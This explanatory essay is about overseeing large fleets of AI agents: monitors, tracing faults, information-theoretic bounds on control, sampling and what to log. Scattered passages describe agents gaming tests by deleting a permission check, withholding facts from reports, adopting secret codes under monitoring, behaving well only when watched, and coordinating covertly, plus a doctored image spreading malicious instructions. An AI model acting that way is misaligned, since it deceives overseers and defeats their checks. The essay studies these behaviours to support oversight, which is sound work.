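# How much information an overseer needs about many interacting AI agents

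## The overseer, the agents and what each can see

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent writes a piece of code, another tests it and another decides what to do next. The overseer is the person, organisation or further AI system that is responsible for the group, has to keep the agents within set limits and has the means to intervene. An overseer can, with patience, read everything a single agent did, but cannot do this for a large group, and so has to choose what to observe, about how many agents, and which of their reports to believe.

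### A fleet of 1,000 coding agents

Suppose a company owns 1,000 coding agents. They share one workspace, which holds the code, the test results and the notes that agents leave for one another. An agent with a large job splits it up and hands the parts to others, and agents also message each other with questions, warnings and finished work. The company and its figures are imaginary, but *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from Schmidt Sciences, describes teams of agents under a single owner as the usual case today.

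If each agent produces 50,000 words a day of messages, code and tool output, the fleet produces 50 million. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the company would need more than 400 full-time readers, who would then have to share what they found. Even one agent can produce too much for a person to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the amount of content relevant to an overseer "massive", because it considers supervision effective only if the person keeps an up-to-date mental model of what the agent is doing. In practice the company will hand much of the reading to monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that read the agents' records and score them for signs of trouble.

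Each monitor has a view, which is the part of the agents' activity it can observe. One monitor may read messages but not files. A manager who inspects only finished code has a different view and gets it later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a human supervisor may approve a plan, watch a stream of actions or examine the final product, and that each position brings different information, delay and workload.

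The agents also form an interaction graph, a network in which each point is an agent and each link is a channel through which two agents affect each other. If each of the 1,000 agents deals regularly with eight others, the graph has 4,000 links out of 499,500 possible pairs. Local information about an agent then covers nine agents, itself and its neighbours, or at most 65 if it includes the neighbours' neighbours. Global information covers the state of every agent and every link.

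Two agents that have never exchanged a message are still linked if one edits a file in the shared workspace that the other reads, so a complete log of messages does not show every link in the graph. If every agent can edit and does read the same configuration file, then all the agents are neighbours, and local information about one agent is no smaller than global information.

### Detecting trouble, tracing it and stopping it

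Suppose one agent removes a permission check from the login module to get a failing test to pass. Forty other agents build on the module over the next two days, and one of them releases a service that lets strangers read customer records. The company wants to notice the leak, find out where it came from and stop it in time, and each of these tasks requires different information.

An overseer can notice the leak with little information. An alarm on unusual traffic to the customer records would be enough, as would a count of failed security tests across the fleet, and neither requires knowing which agent did what. But the overseer does need to monitor broadly, because one who leaves out released services will miss this leak, however closely they follow everything else.

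To trace the leak, an investigator has to work backwards from the service to find which agent released it, whose code it relied on, who had changed that code and on what instruction. A log sorted by time makes this difficult because it mixes hundreds of unrelated events in any busy minute. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead recommends a partial order, a record in which one event precedes another only if the later event depended on the earlier one through an observation, a remembered conclusion or a message. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, gave the Australian government similar advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. They write that the planning behind a decision is scattered over many agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, even where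 every agent's own actions are recorded and easy to read.

To stop the leak, the overseer needs early information more than detailed information. It must know which of the forty agents are about to release something before the release happens. When an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person it asks gets what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, doubts for related reasons that emergency kill switches and rollbacks will always work on agents.

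Some faults also spread quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one doctored image spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, a fault reaches a whole fleet of 1,000 agents in ten rounds and a fleet of a million in twenty. If the overseer's information is three rounds old, eight times as many agents are affected as it shows.

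A company that cannot trace a fault can still intervene by freezing every release, but this leaves 1,000 agents idle. Better tracing lets it freeze fewer releases. Individual developers already make similar trade-offs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it in real time and review the result. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, whatever limits they had set.

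### Why checking each agent alone can fail

Even if the company tests every agent separately and admits only those that pass, the overseer still needs to consider the graph, because such tests miss risks that arise when agents interact. Most safety evaluations currently examine models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors that this kind of testing leaves out: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Network effects bear most directly on the overseer's problem. They result from how the agents are connected, and because of them an agent can work as intended and still contribute to harm across the whole system.

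Small errors grow as information passes along a chain of agents. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

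If that loss were spread evenly, each step would lose roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. An inspector who compared a rewrite with the version before it would find about 94% of the answers intact and might well approve it. The figures are dated, since GPT-3.5 was already old when the experiment appeared. A writer told to be funny may also drop details, and the score does not distinguish missing facts from false ones.

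Newer evidence points the same way, except on Python code. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, which should restore the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, three leading models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. On Python code, 17 of the 19 preserved the content. These results are reassuring about the code that the company's agents pass around, but less so about the plans, summaries and bug reports that accompany it. The test also used one model in successive sessions, not a network of agents that might catch or worsen each other's mistakes.

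Laban and colleagues also found that a short test can be misleading about a long chain. After two edits, the models GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. If they had lost the same proportion in every later round trip, they would have finished at about 41 and 39, but they finished at 48.3 and 64.1. So the company has to test chains as long as the ones it runs, because it can't calculate their error by measuring one handoff and multiplying.

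Agents can also fail together. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the fleet has a 1% chance of mishandling some rare kind of input. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each time that input arrives, and hardly ever more than twenty. If all the agents run on the same model and share the flaw completely, the average is still ten, but the entire fleet fails one time in 100 on average and no agent fails the rest of the time. Testing any single agent gives a failure rate of 1% in both cases.

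Review by a second agent loses value for the same reason. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, both will miss the same fault one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with identical blind spots. Real fleets presumably fall in between. Hammond and colleagues infer the danger from the small number of models that underlie most agents, and do not measure how often agents' failures coincide.

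Another of their experiments suggests that variety does not fully solve the problem. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which a car makes way for an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which it moves left. On the same simulated road, the two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the special training. Each driver followed the rules it had learned, so the failure came from pairing them, and no test of one driver alone would have revealed it.

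Groups of agents can do things that none of their members can do alone. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who tried to produce vulnerable code with a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters split the job so that each model got the part it could do and would not refuse, the success rate was 43%. This undermines the assumption that a set of agents is safe because every member passed its tests. However, a human planned the division of labour, so the result does not prove that agents would arrive at it unaided.

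The graph can also change after the day of the test, which Hammond and colleagues call rewiring. Agents may come to favour partners that take less time or fewer resources to deal with, and some then become far more central than anyone intended. In the company's fleet, an agent that proves good at resolving conflicts between edits might start with eight neighbours and end up with three hundred. Its errors would then matter much more, even if its error rate stayed the same.

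Much of this was still anticipation when Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025, and they said they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. More evidence has appeared since then. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) lists three prominent incidents within a year in which the involvement of several agents was important, including one where a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. One of its lessons is that safety properties often fail to compose, meaning that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe.

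### Limits on communication and reasons to conceal

An agent often knows something relevant that the overseer does not, even though the overseer could ask the agents what is going on. This is called information asymmetry, and Hammond and colleagues trace it to two sources.

One is the limit on communication. Messages can only be so long, and some decisions cannot wait for a full account. The agent that removed the permission check may have had three lines for its summary and used them to describe the test that now passes. Or it may have mentioned the removal in the fortieth paragraph of a report that nobody had time to read. Longer messages, better summaries and more readers all help with this.

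Longer report forms do little when an agent has reasons to conceal something. If the company scores agents by the tests they pass, an agent that tries to raise its score has nothing to gain from mentioning a missing check, however much space the form provides. Economists know the problem from the used-car trade, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not. Even an honest seller suffers, because the buyer cannot take anyone's word. To counter what economists would call strategic reporting, the overseer needs independent inspection or incentives that reward honesty.

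When something is missing from a report, the overseer can't tell whether an agent concealed it or lacked the room to include it. A company that mistakes concealment for a lack of room will spend money on bandwidth and learn nothing new. Hammond and colleagues expect strategic reasons for withholding information to become the more important limit as agents grow more capable. Closer monitoring may make concealment worse, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring agents' reasoning and messages can push them towards secret codes when the overseer's constraints conflict with their objectives.

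### Who is asking

This question is now attracting research funding. On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, opened a joint funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, lists grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, an August deadline and plans to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

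Google DeepMind writes that new collective behaviour can emerge suddenly when large groups of agents interact, and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". The text of the call published by Schmidt Sciences asks for methods that would let overseers who see only part of the system detect, attribute, discourage and control unsafe behaviour. It also asks for ways to trace a failure back to particular agents or chains of delegation, and for displays that let a person question a population of agents while it runs. It criticises several existing definitions of collective agency, some because they would require too many observations and interventions to be feasible, and others because their abstractions are hard to apply to a real system.

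Governments and policy institutes have also begun to take an interest. The Australian report is one example. Another is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026), a memo from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, which concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks.

The funders mainly have in mind agents that belong to many different owners, none of whom can inspect the others' machines. The company with 1,000 coding agents is better placed because it owns the workspace, can decide what to record there and can switch off any agent. But it can't watch every agent closely, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention to the agents that deserve scrutiny.

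## Calculating how much information control requires

Before the company chooses what to record, it can estimate how much it needs to know. Information theory measures this in bits, and a few results from control theory give the minimum number of bits required for a task, such as restarting every compromised agent. The minimum is often small. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what increases the amount of information needed to control a fleet.

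### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about the state of a system. If a state X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely agents has log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Entropy is low when one answer is much likelier than the others. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 coding agents independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. Each agent's condition then has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, because "healthy" is nearly always the right guess. Because the agents are independent, their entropies add, so identifying exactly which ones are compromised takes about 81 bits on average.

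A rough count gives a similar figure. About ten agents will be compromised, and listing their identity numbers at ten bits each takes 100 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 22 bits, but the overseer needs a few more bits to learn how long the list is.

The figure of 81 bits holds only if the agents' risks are independent. If the agents either all have a flaw or all lack it, the same 1% risk amounts to only 0.08 bits for the entire fleet.

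Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C. Let X be the condition of the fleet and C a monitor's list of suspects. A perfect monitor provides all 81 bits. A monitor that flags 90% of compromised agents and 1% of healthy ones provides about 50 bits, although it classifies almost 99% of the agents correctly, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. If a monitor's flags have nothing to do with the agents' condition, it provides zero bits, however much it reads.

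### What a controller gains by looking

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connected these quantities to control. In their model, a controller observes a system in state X and chooses an action C based on that observation, and the action moves the system to a new state X′. The controller does well if it reduces entropy, meaning that it forces a wide range of possible starting states into a narrow range of final ones.

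A controller can do some of this without observing anything, as a hand brake slows a car whatever the car is doing. Engineers call this open-loop control, and "blind" is a convenient shorthand. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. The bound is then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

Each bit of information that the controller gathers therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what blind action could achieve.

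Their smallest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that can't see the state can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown state produces another unknown state. A controller that can see the state flips it only when it is 1, so the system always ends at 0. The controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) adds a faulty sensor. If the sensor misreads the state 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and a controller that acts on it removes the same amount of uncertainty.

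A controller can also waste information. Suppose the bit is 1, the wrong state, only 1% of the time, and the sensor errs 1% of the time. The sensor provides about 0.06 bits, but a controller that follows every reading leaves the bit in the wrong state 1% of the time, the same as if it had never acted. The bound limits what a controller can achieve with the information it has, but does not guarantee that the controller will achieve it.

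The 2004 proof is short. Consider all the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action, c. On those occasions it does what a blind controller would do if it always took action c and started from the states that lead to c. Its reduction in entropy on those occasions is therefore at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

Someone who does not know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities gives H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

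The proof also shows why B has to cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a service has one of four equally likely faults, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the company has a repair script for each. The right script fixes the service, while a wrong one leaves it in one of 16 equally likely broken configurations. Choosing a script without seeing the fault raises the entropy from 2 bits to about 3.8. An engineer who can see the fault uses 2 bits of information and removes all 2 bits of uncertainty. If B were the largest reduction possible from the actual starting distribution without seeing the fault, it would be about −1.8 bits, and the formula would wrongly limit the engineer to removing about 0.2 bits. But once the engineer has seen the fault, the starting point is a single known state, from which a fixed script works perfectly.

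### Restarting all the agents or only the right ones

The company can remove all 81 bits of uncertainty about its fleet without any information, by restarting every agent from a clean copy. Touchette and Lloyd call this kind of action dissipative, because it sends many different starting states to the same final state. It makes B so large that the bound requires no observation. If the company could only rearrange states, as flipping a bit does, B would be zero and removing 81 bits would take at least 81 bits of information.

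However, restarting all 1,000 agents destroys the unfinished work of about 990 healthy ones. Even if the company learns only which groups contain a compromised agent, it can avoid some of this loss by restarting just those groups.

| What the overseer knows | Information needed | Agents restarted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1,000 |
| Which of 20 groups of 50 contain a compromised agent | 19 bits | 395 |
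| Which of 100 groups of ten contain a compromised agent | 45 bits | 96 |
| Exactly which agents are compromised | 81 bits | 10 |

The first 19 bits save about 600 agents from unnecessary restarts, and the last 36 save fewer than 90. A company that can tolerate some of these restarts can manage with much less than full knowledge.

How much the company should pay for the information depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose restarting an agent wastes $50 of work, and a compromised agent that keeps running does $1,000 of damage. Restarting every agent costs $50,000 and leaving them all running costs about $10,000, so without information the company should do nothing. With perfect information it would restart only the ten compromised agents, for $500, so the 81 bits are worth at most $9,500. If each compromised agent does $20,000 of damage, leaving them all running costs $200,000. Restarting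 every agent is then the better choice without information, and perfect information is worth $49,500. It can never be worth more than that in this example, however much damage the agents do, because the company can always restart them all for $50,000.

This holds only if the restart works and comes in time. A blind restart can't undo all the damage if a compromised agent has already copied customer records or planted instructions in a shared file that the restarted agents will read again. For such harms B is small, and the company has to gather information or prevent the harm beforehand.

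### Enough responses and enough bits per step

Information is of limited use to an overseer who has too few ways to act on it. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces D possible disturbances, its regulator has R possible responses, and under any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. Measured as entropy, the uncertainty of the outcome is at least the uncertainty of the disturbance minus that of the response.

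If the company's agents can develop 1,000 different faults and the overseer has three buttons (pause, roll back and reassign), at least 334 different outcomes remain possible. A restart that clears every fault doesn't meet the law's condition, so one button can be enough when acting without knowing the fault causes little disruption. The law matters most for selective control. An overseer with a single switch for the whole fleet can use only one bit at a time, even if a perfect monitor supplies 81. To restart exactly the compromised agents, the company needs a separate control for each agent as well as a monitor.

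So far the uncertainty has been fixed, but many problems grow while the overseer watches. The data-rate theorem, which control engineers proved in several versions around the turn of the century, covers this case. Take a linear system whose deviations from the target multiply by fixed factors at every step, and a sensor that sends the controller R bits per step. The controller can keep the deviations bounded only if

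R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the growth factors λᵢ larger than 1. Deviations that shrink on their own need no bits.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that a deviation lies within some interval. If deviations double at each step, so does the width of the interval. One bit can tell the controller which half contains the deviation, which returns the interval to its previous width. With less than one bit per step, the interval keeps widening and the controller loses track of the deviation. Anything above one bit leaves room to correct for noise and recover from a bad start.

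Touchette and Lloyd found the same arithmetic in the logistic map, a chaotic system where nearby starting points move apart at every step. If every available action stretches small differences by a factor of at least 2^λ, the controller needs at least λ bits per measurement. In their simulations with about 10,000 starting points, entropy rose while the system ran freely, then fell quickly once a controller began making small corrections near the target. When they switched the controller off in a single run, the instability returned at once.

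Suppose that each of the company's 1,000 agents has its own deviation, such as a backlog of unreviewed changes, and that each deviation doubles every step independently of the others. The overseer then needs more than 1,000 bits per step, at least one for each agent. If the deviations grow by only 10% per step, about 138 bits per step are enough. If the agents instead share a single disturbance, such as an error in a configuration file that affects them all equally, one number describes it. Even if that disturbance doubles every step, the overseer needs only slightly more than 1 bit per step for all 1,000 agents.

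The amount of information control requires therefore depends mainly on how many errors can arise independently and how fast they grow, rather than on the number of agents. Twenty teams whose members always drift together need 20 bits per step, whether each team has five members or fifty. A company designing a fleet can lower the requirement by, for example, having agents work from common versions of files, but a shared error then reaches every agent. The low figure for a shared disturbance also assumes that one correction works for all the agents. If they react differently to the same error, their deviations separate and the requirement rises again.

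Real coding agents are not linear systems, and nobody can estimate their growth factor very precisely from logs. So the theorem is more useful for judging which fleets will take a lot of information to control than for calculating how much monitoring a fleet needs.

### What these bounds leave out

All these results count only the relevant bits, not every bit in a log. At a guess of ten bits per word, the fleet's daily 50 million words come to 500 million bits, of which the overseer needs 81 to name the compromised agents. But the bounds do not include the work of finding those 81 bits, and a monitor may have to read everything to extract them. When Touchette and Lloyd extended their bound to continuous control, they counted only what the latest observation adds to the controller's history, so an overseer gains nothing from a second copy of the same report.

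A more serious gap is that entropy may be low even when the outcome is bad. If attackers have taken over all 1,000 agents, the entropy is zero because there is no uncertainty about which agents are compromised. A healthy fleet may have high entropy in other respects, since its agents work on different problems in different ways. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, and describe the ability to limit it as a prerequisite.

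One can repair this by replacing entropy with a goal. Let s be the controller's probability of reaching the goal and b the best probability that any blind controller could achieve from the same starting point. If s is larger than b, the controller's actions must share at least

s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))

bits with the state of the system. The reasoning is again short. Take the controller's actions and shuffle them, so that each action occurs as often as before but has no connection to the state. The shuffled controller is blind, so it succeeds with probability b at most. Mutual information measures how different the original pairing of states and actions is from the shuffled one, and a large difference in success requires a large difference in the pairings.

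Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 agents is compromised, and the goal is to restart only that agent. An overseer who chooses at random succeeds one time in 1,000. To succeed 90% of the time, the overseer needs at least 8.5 bits of information. Identifying the agent with certainty takes 10 bits. Under the original bound, the overseer would need no information, because restarting every agent also removes the uncertainty. The version with a goal rules out a full restart because that would restart the healthy agents too.

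Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, also start from a goal, but they ask what achieving it reveals about the rules of the environment. They consider an environment with n states and m possible actions, and assume that every possible set of rules for moving between states is initially equally likely. They prove that a fixed policy that is optimal for some reward that is not the same everywhere conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about those rules. With ten states and four actions, this comes to 20 bits. Writing the policy as a table with one action per state also takes 20 bits, so all the information in the policy is about how the environment works.

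This is different from the 81 bits, which describe the fleet's current condition, on the assumption that the overseer knows what a restart does. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result: an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that model must become more accurate as the agent's performance improves or its goals become more complex. An overseer guiding a fleet through a long recovery is probably in a similar position. It needs to know which agents are in trouble and how the fleet will respond to each intervention, and more monitoring data does not automatically provide the second kind of knowledge.

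### How many agents to watch

No overseer could learn a separate response to every possible state of a large fleet. Even if each agent can only be healthy or compromised, 1,000 agents have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states, a number with 302 digits. But if the agents are interchangeable, the overseer can just count how many are compromised, which leaves 1,001 possibilities. Researchers call this a mean-field approach because it replaces the individual agents with their overall distribution.

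Anand and Qu (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, reduce the problem further by having a central decision-maker look at only a sample of the n local agents. The decision-maker first learns a policy for an imaginary system with only k agents. When it runs the real system, it draws a new random sample of k agents at each step and acts as if they were the whole population. The idea comes partly from queueing theory, where a dispatcher can do well by comparing two randomly chosen queues and sending the next job to the better one.

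Anand and Qu prove that when an overseer watches a random sample of k agents, the loss compared with the best policy for an overseer who sees everyone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Halving the loss therefore requires watching four times as many agents. As in opinion polling, sampling works because a random sample gives a good picture of how many agents are in each condition. With 1,000 agents in two possible conditions, their sampling inequality guarantees that a sample of 100 comes within 15 percentage points of the true share at least 97% of the time.

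The rate is more informative than the guarantee itself. Anand and Qu's formula multiplies the sampling error by a factor that grows quickly as future rewards count for more. In their simulations, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as a reward now. At that value, with two conditions per agent, two possible commands and perfect learning, the formula limits the loss from sampling 100 of 1,000 agents to about 48 times the largest one-step reward. Any two policies can differ by at most 20 times that reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out until the sample reaches about 470 agents.

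Actual losses may be much smaller than the formula allows. Anand and Qu simulated a regulator trying to moderate electricity users' demand and a dispatcher assigning jobs to queues. Results improved as the sample grew, but the largest simulation had 50 agents, far fewer than the company's fleet.

The theorem also applies only to agents that follow the same rules. Anand and Qu allow for different types by treating an agent's type as part of its condition, but all agents of one type must behave alike. In their model, an agent's next condition depends only on its own present condition and that of the central decision-maker, so one local agent cannot directly infect, mislead or overload another. The company's agents constantly affect each other through the shared workspace, so the theorem does not cover a fault that spreads from agent to agent. Other methods model direct links between agents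 and ignore agents beyond a certain distance, but they require a lot of computation when each agent has many neighbours.

In a second paper, *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024), the local agents also act. Each agent samples k − 1 others before choosing an action. The loss still shrinks at about 1/√k, and its upper bound does not grow with the number of agents, so a fleet ten times the size does not need a sample ten times as large. This result depends on all the agents working towards one shared reward. The paper leaves competing agents and more complex differences between agents to future work.

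*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) extends this work to agents with less information. The central agent sees only k local agents per step, and each local agent sees only its own condition and the central agent's. The method alternates between improving the central policy and the local policy, holding the other fixed, and keeps a change only if it appears to raise the shared reward by enough. It ends close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing alone. The remaining gap again shrinks at about 1/√k as k grows.

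That is a weaker result than coming close to the best possible policy. Suppose the company would benefit if agents wrote careful summaries and the overseer read them. If the agents write none and the overseer never reads, neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, so they are in equilibrium even though the company is worse off. Anand and Karmarkar accept this limitation because agents with such restricted views do not have enough information to learn or carry out the best joint policy.

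### Rare offenders and misleading averages

Sampling works well for questions about the fleet as a whole, such as how many agents are idle or how long the queue for tests has become. It works badly when a few agents cause most of the harm. Suppose five of the 1,000 agents are inserting security holes. If the overseer watches 100 agents at random, the chance of including at least one offender is

1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996) ≈ 41%.

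The overseer must watch about 450 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five offenders, and about 990 to have the same chance of including all five. These figures assume that the overseer recognises every offender it watches. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 100 falls to about 23%.

Drawing a fresh sample every day helps if the offenders keep offending. With 100 agents a day, the chance of having watched at least one of the five offenders passes 95% on the sixth day. It is only 65% after two days, which is how long the faulty login module in the earlier example took to reach a released service. An offender that can predict when the overseer will watch it can behave well on those days, so the sample has to be unpredictable as well as random.

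The subsampling theorems are consistent with all of this because their guarantees apply to an average reward. Each agent's score makes up 1/1,000 of that average. If every score lies between 0 and 1, five agents that drop from the best score to the worst lower the average by 0.005. A policy that ignores those five agents is therefore close to optimal as measured by the average, even if one of them has exposed every customer's records.

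Averages on a dashboard can mislead in the same way. Suppose 2% of the fleet's changes fail a security test. The next month, the failure rate falls to 1.7% for 995 agents but rises to 50% for the other five. If all the agents make the same number of changes, the fleet's failure rate falls to 1.94%, so the dashboard shows a small improvement despite the sharp decline in five agents' work.

If the company judges the fleet by its worst agent instead of its average, it can no longer rely on the sampling theorems, which require an average. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 agents includes the worst one only 10% of the time. Sampling more agents is an inefficient remedy because each inspection reveals so little. If five of the 1,000 agents are offenders, inspecting one agent removes about 0.045 bits of uncertainty on average, since the agent is almost always fine. Identifying all five takes about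 43 bits, so at that rate the overseer has to inspect nearly every agent.

Asking about many agents at once can be far more efficient than inspecting them one at a time. If the offenders all open customer records and no other agent does, the overseer can ask whether any agent in a random group of 130 has opened them. The chance of a yes is about even, so the answer provides close to one bit of information, more than twenty times as much as inspecting one agent. The overseer can then split each group that contains an offender and ask again. This requires a record of every agent's access to customer data, including agents that nobody is watching closely.

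## Choosing what to record and who can record it

The company has to start logging access to customer records before anyone asks who opened them, so it must choose what to record without knowing which fault it will later investigate. Storage is a minor constraint. At six bytes per word, the fleet's 50 million words a day take up 300 megabytes, or about 110 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is usually a bigger problem, since the text contains data about customers and employees. Each kind of record can also mislead an investigator who reads too much into it.

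### Who acted, and with what authority

A record of identity and ownership shows which agent acted and which person answers for it. The company gives each running agent its own number and links that number to a named employee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends numbering individual copies because many agents can run at once from the same model and instructions. This register takes up almost no space, but it connects an employee to everything their agents do. It becomes misleading when agents share credentials. If 30 agents log in through one service account, the log correctly attributes the deleted permission check to that account but doesn't show which agent deleted it.

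A record of permissions shows whether the agent was allowed to do what it did at the time. It has to include past settings with their dates, which come to a few megabytes at most. It holds little personal data, but a complete list of who can open what would be very useful to an attacker. The permission in force can also differ from the one the agent applied. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a buyer authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. An investigator who looked only at the settings would conclude that the agent had ignored a limit it never saw, so the log should also include each check of the permissions.

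A record of delegation shows whose instructions an agent acted on. Each entry needs the sender, the receiver, the task and the permissions that went with it. These entries are short, but they can reveal a lot about what employees ask for. They also don't show whether an agent was entitled to make a request. An agent without access to customer records can ask one that has access to open them, and the second agent will tend to treat the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and they counter it by narrowing permissions at each handoff and checking authority again before every sensitive action.

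### What the agents did and exchanged

A log of actions and tool calls shows what changed and when. From it, the company could tell which agent deleted the permission check and which one released the faulty service. The calls themselves are small, but a single database query can return thousands of customer records, so the company may prefer to log only the query. The software that carries out the calls should write the entries, because an agent's own summary is a self-report and needs separate treatment. Even a complete action log can lead an investigator to look for a single culprit when the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

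Messages show what agents told one another. They are part of the 300 megabytes a day, so they take little storage, but they are among the worst records for privacy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. A message archive will collect such leaks and expose them to everyone who can search it. It can also mislead, because it contains what the sender wrote but not what the receiver understood. One remedy is interpretation logging, in which the receiver also records what it inferred from the message. This helps an investigator find where an invented detail entered the chain.

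A history of shared memory shows which version of a file or note an agent relied on. If the workspace holds 10 gigabytes and agents edit it 20,000 times a day, saving a full copy after each edit would take 200 terabytes daily. Saving only the changes, at two kilobytes each, would take 40 megabytes. Keeping a history also makes personal data harder to delete, because old versions still contain it.

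A file's existence can also mislead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 addresses. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who created the file and from what source would have distinguished it from a real export.

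### What went on inside an agent

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can suggest why an agent did something. The agent that removed the permission check might have written that the check was blocking a test. The reasoning can be several times as long as the visible output and may repeat any private data the agent has read. An agent's stated plan can also differ from the strategy it follows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still rates reasoning as one of the best available records, partly because agents cannot solve some problems without writing certain things down. An overseer can therefore probably rely on it more for long calculations than for one-line edits. A company that rents its models depends on the vendor for this text and may receive only a summary.

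Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Researchers hope to find patterns in them that indicate, for example, that an agent is coordinating with others even when its messages look innocent. Storage does matter here. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 1.3 megabytes of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the fleet outputs 65 million tokens a day, that is about 85 terabytes of activations, more than 250,000 times as much data as the text.

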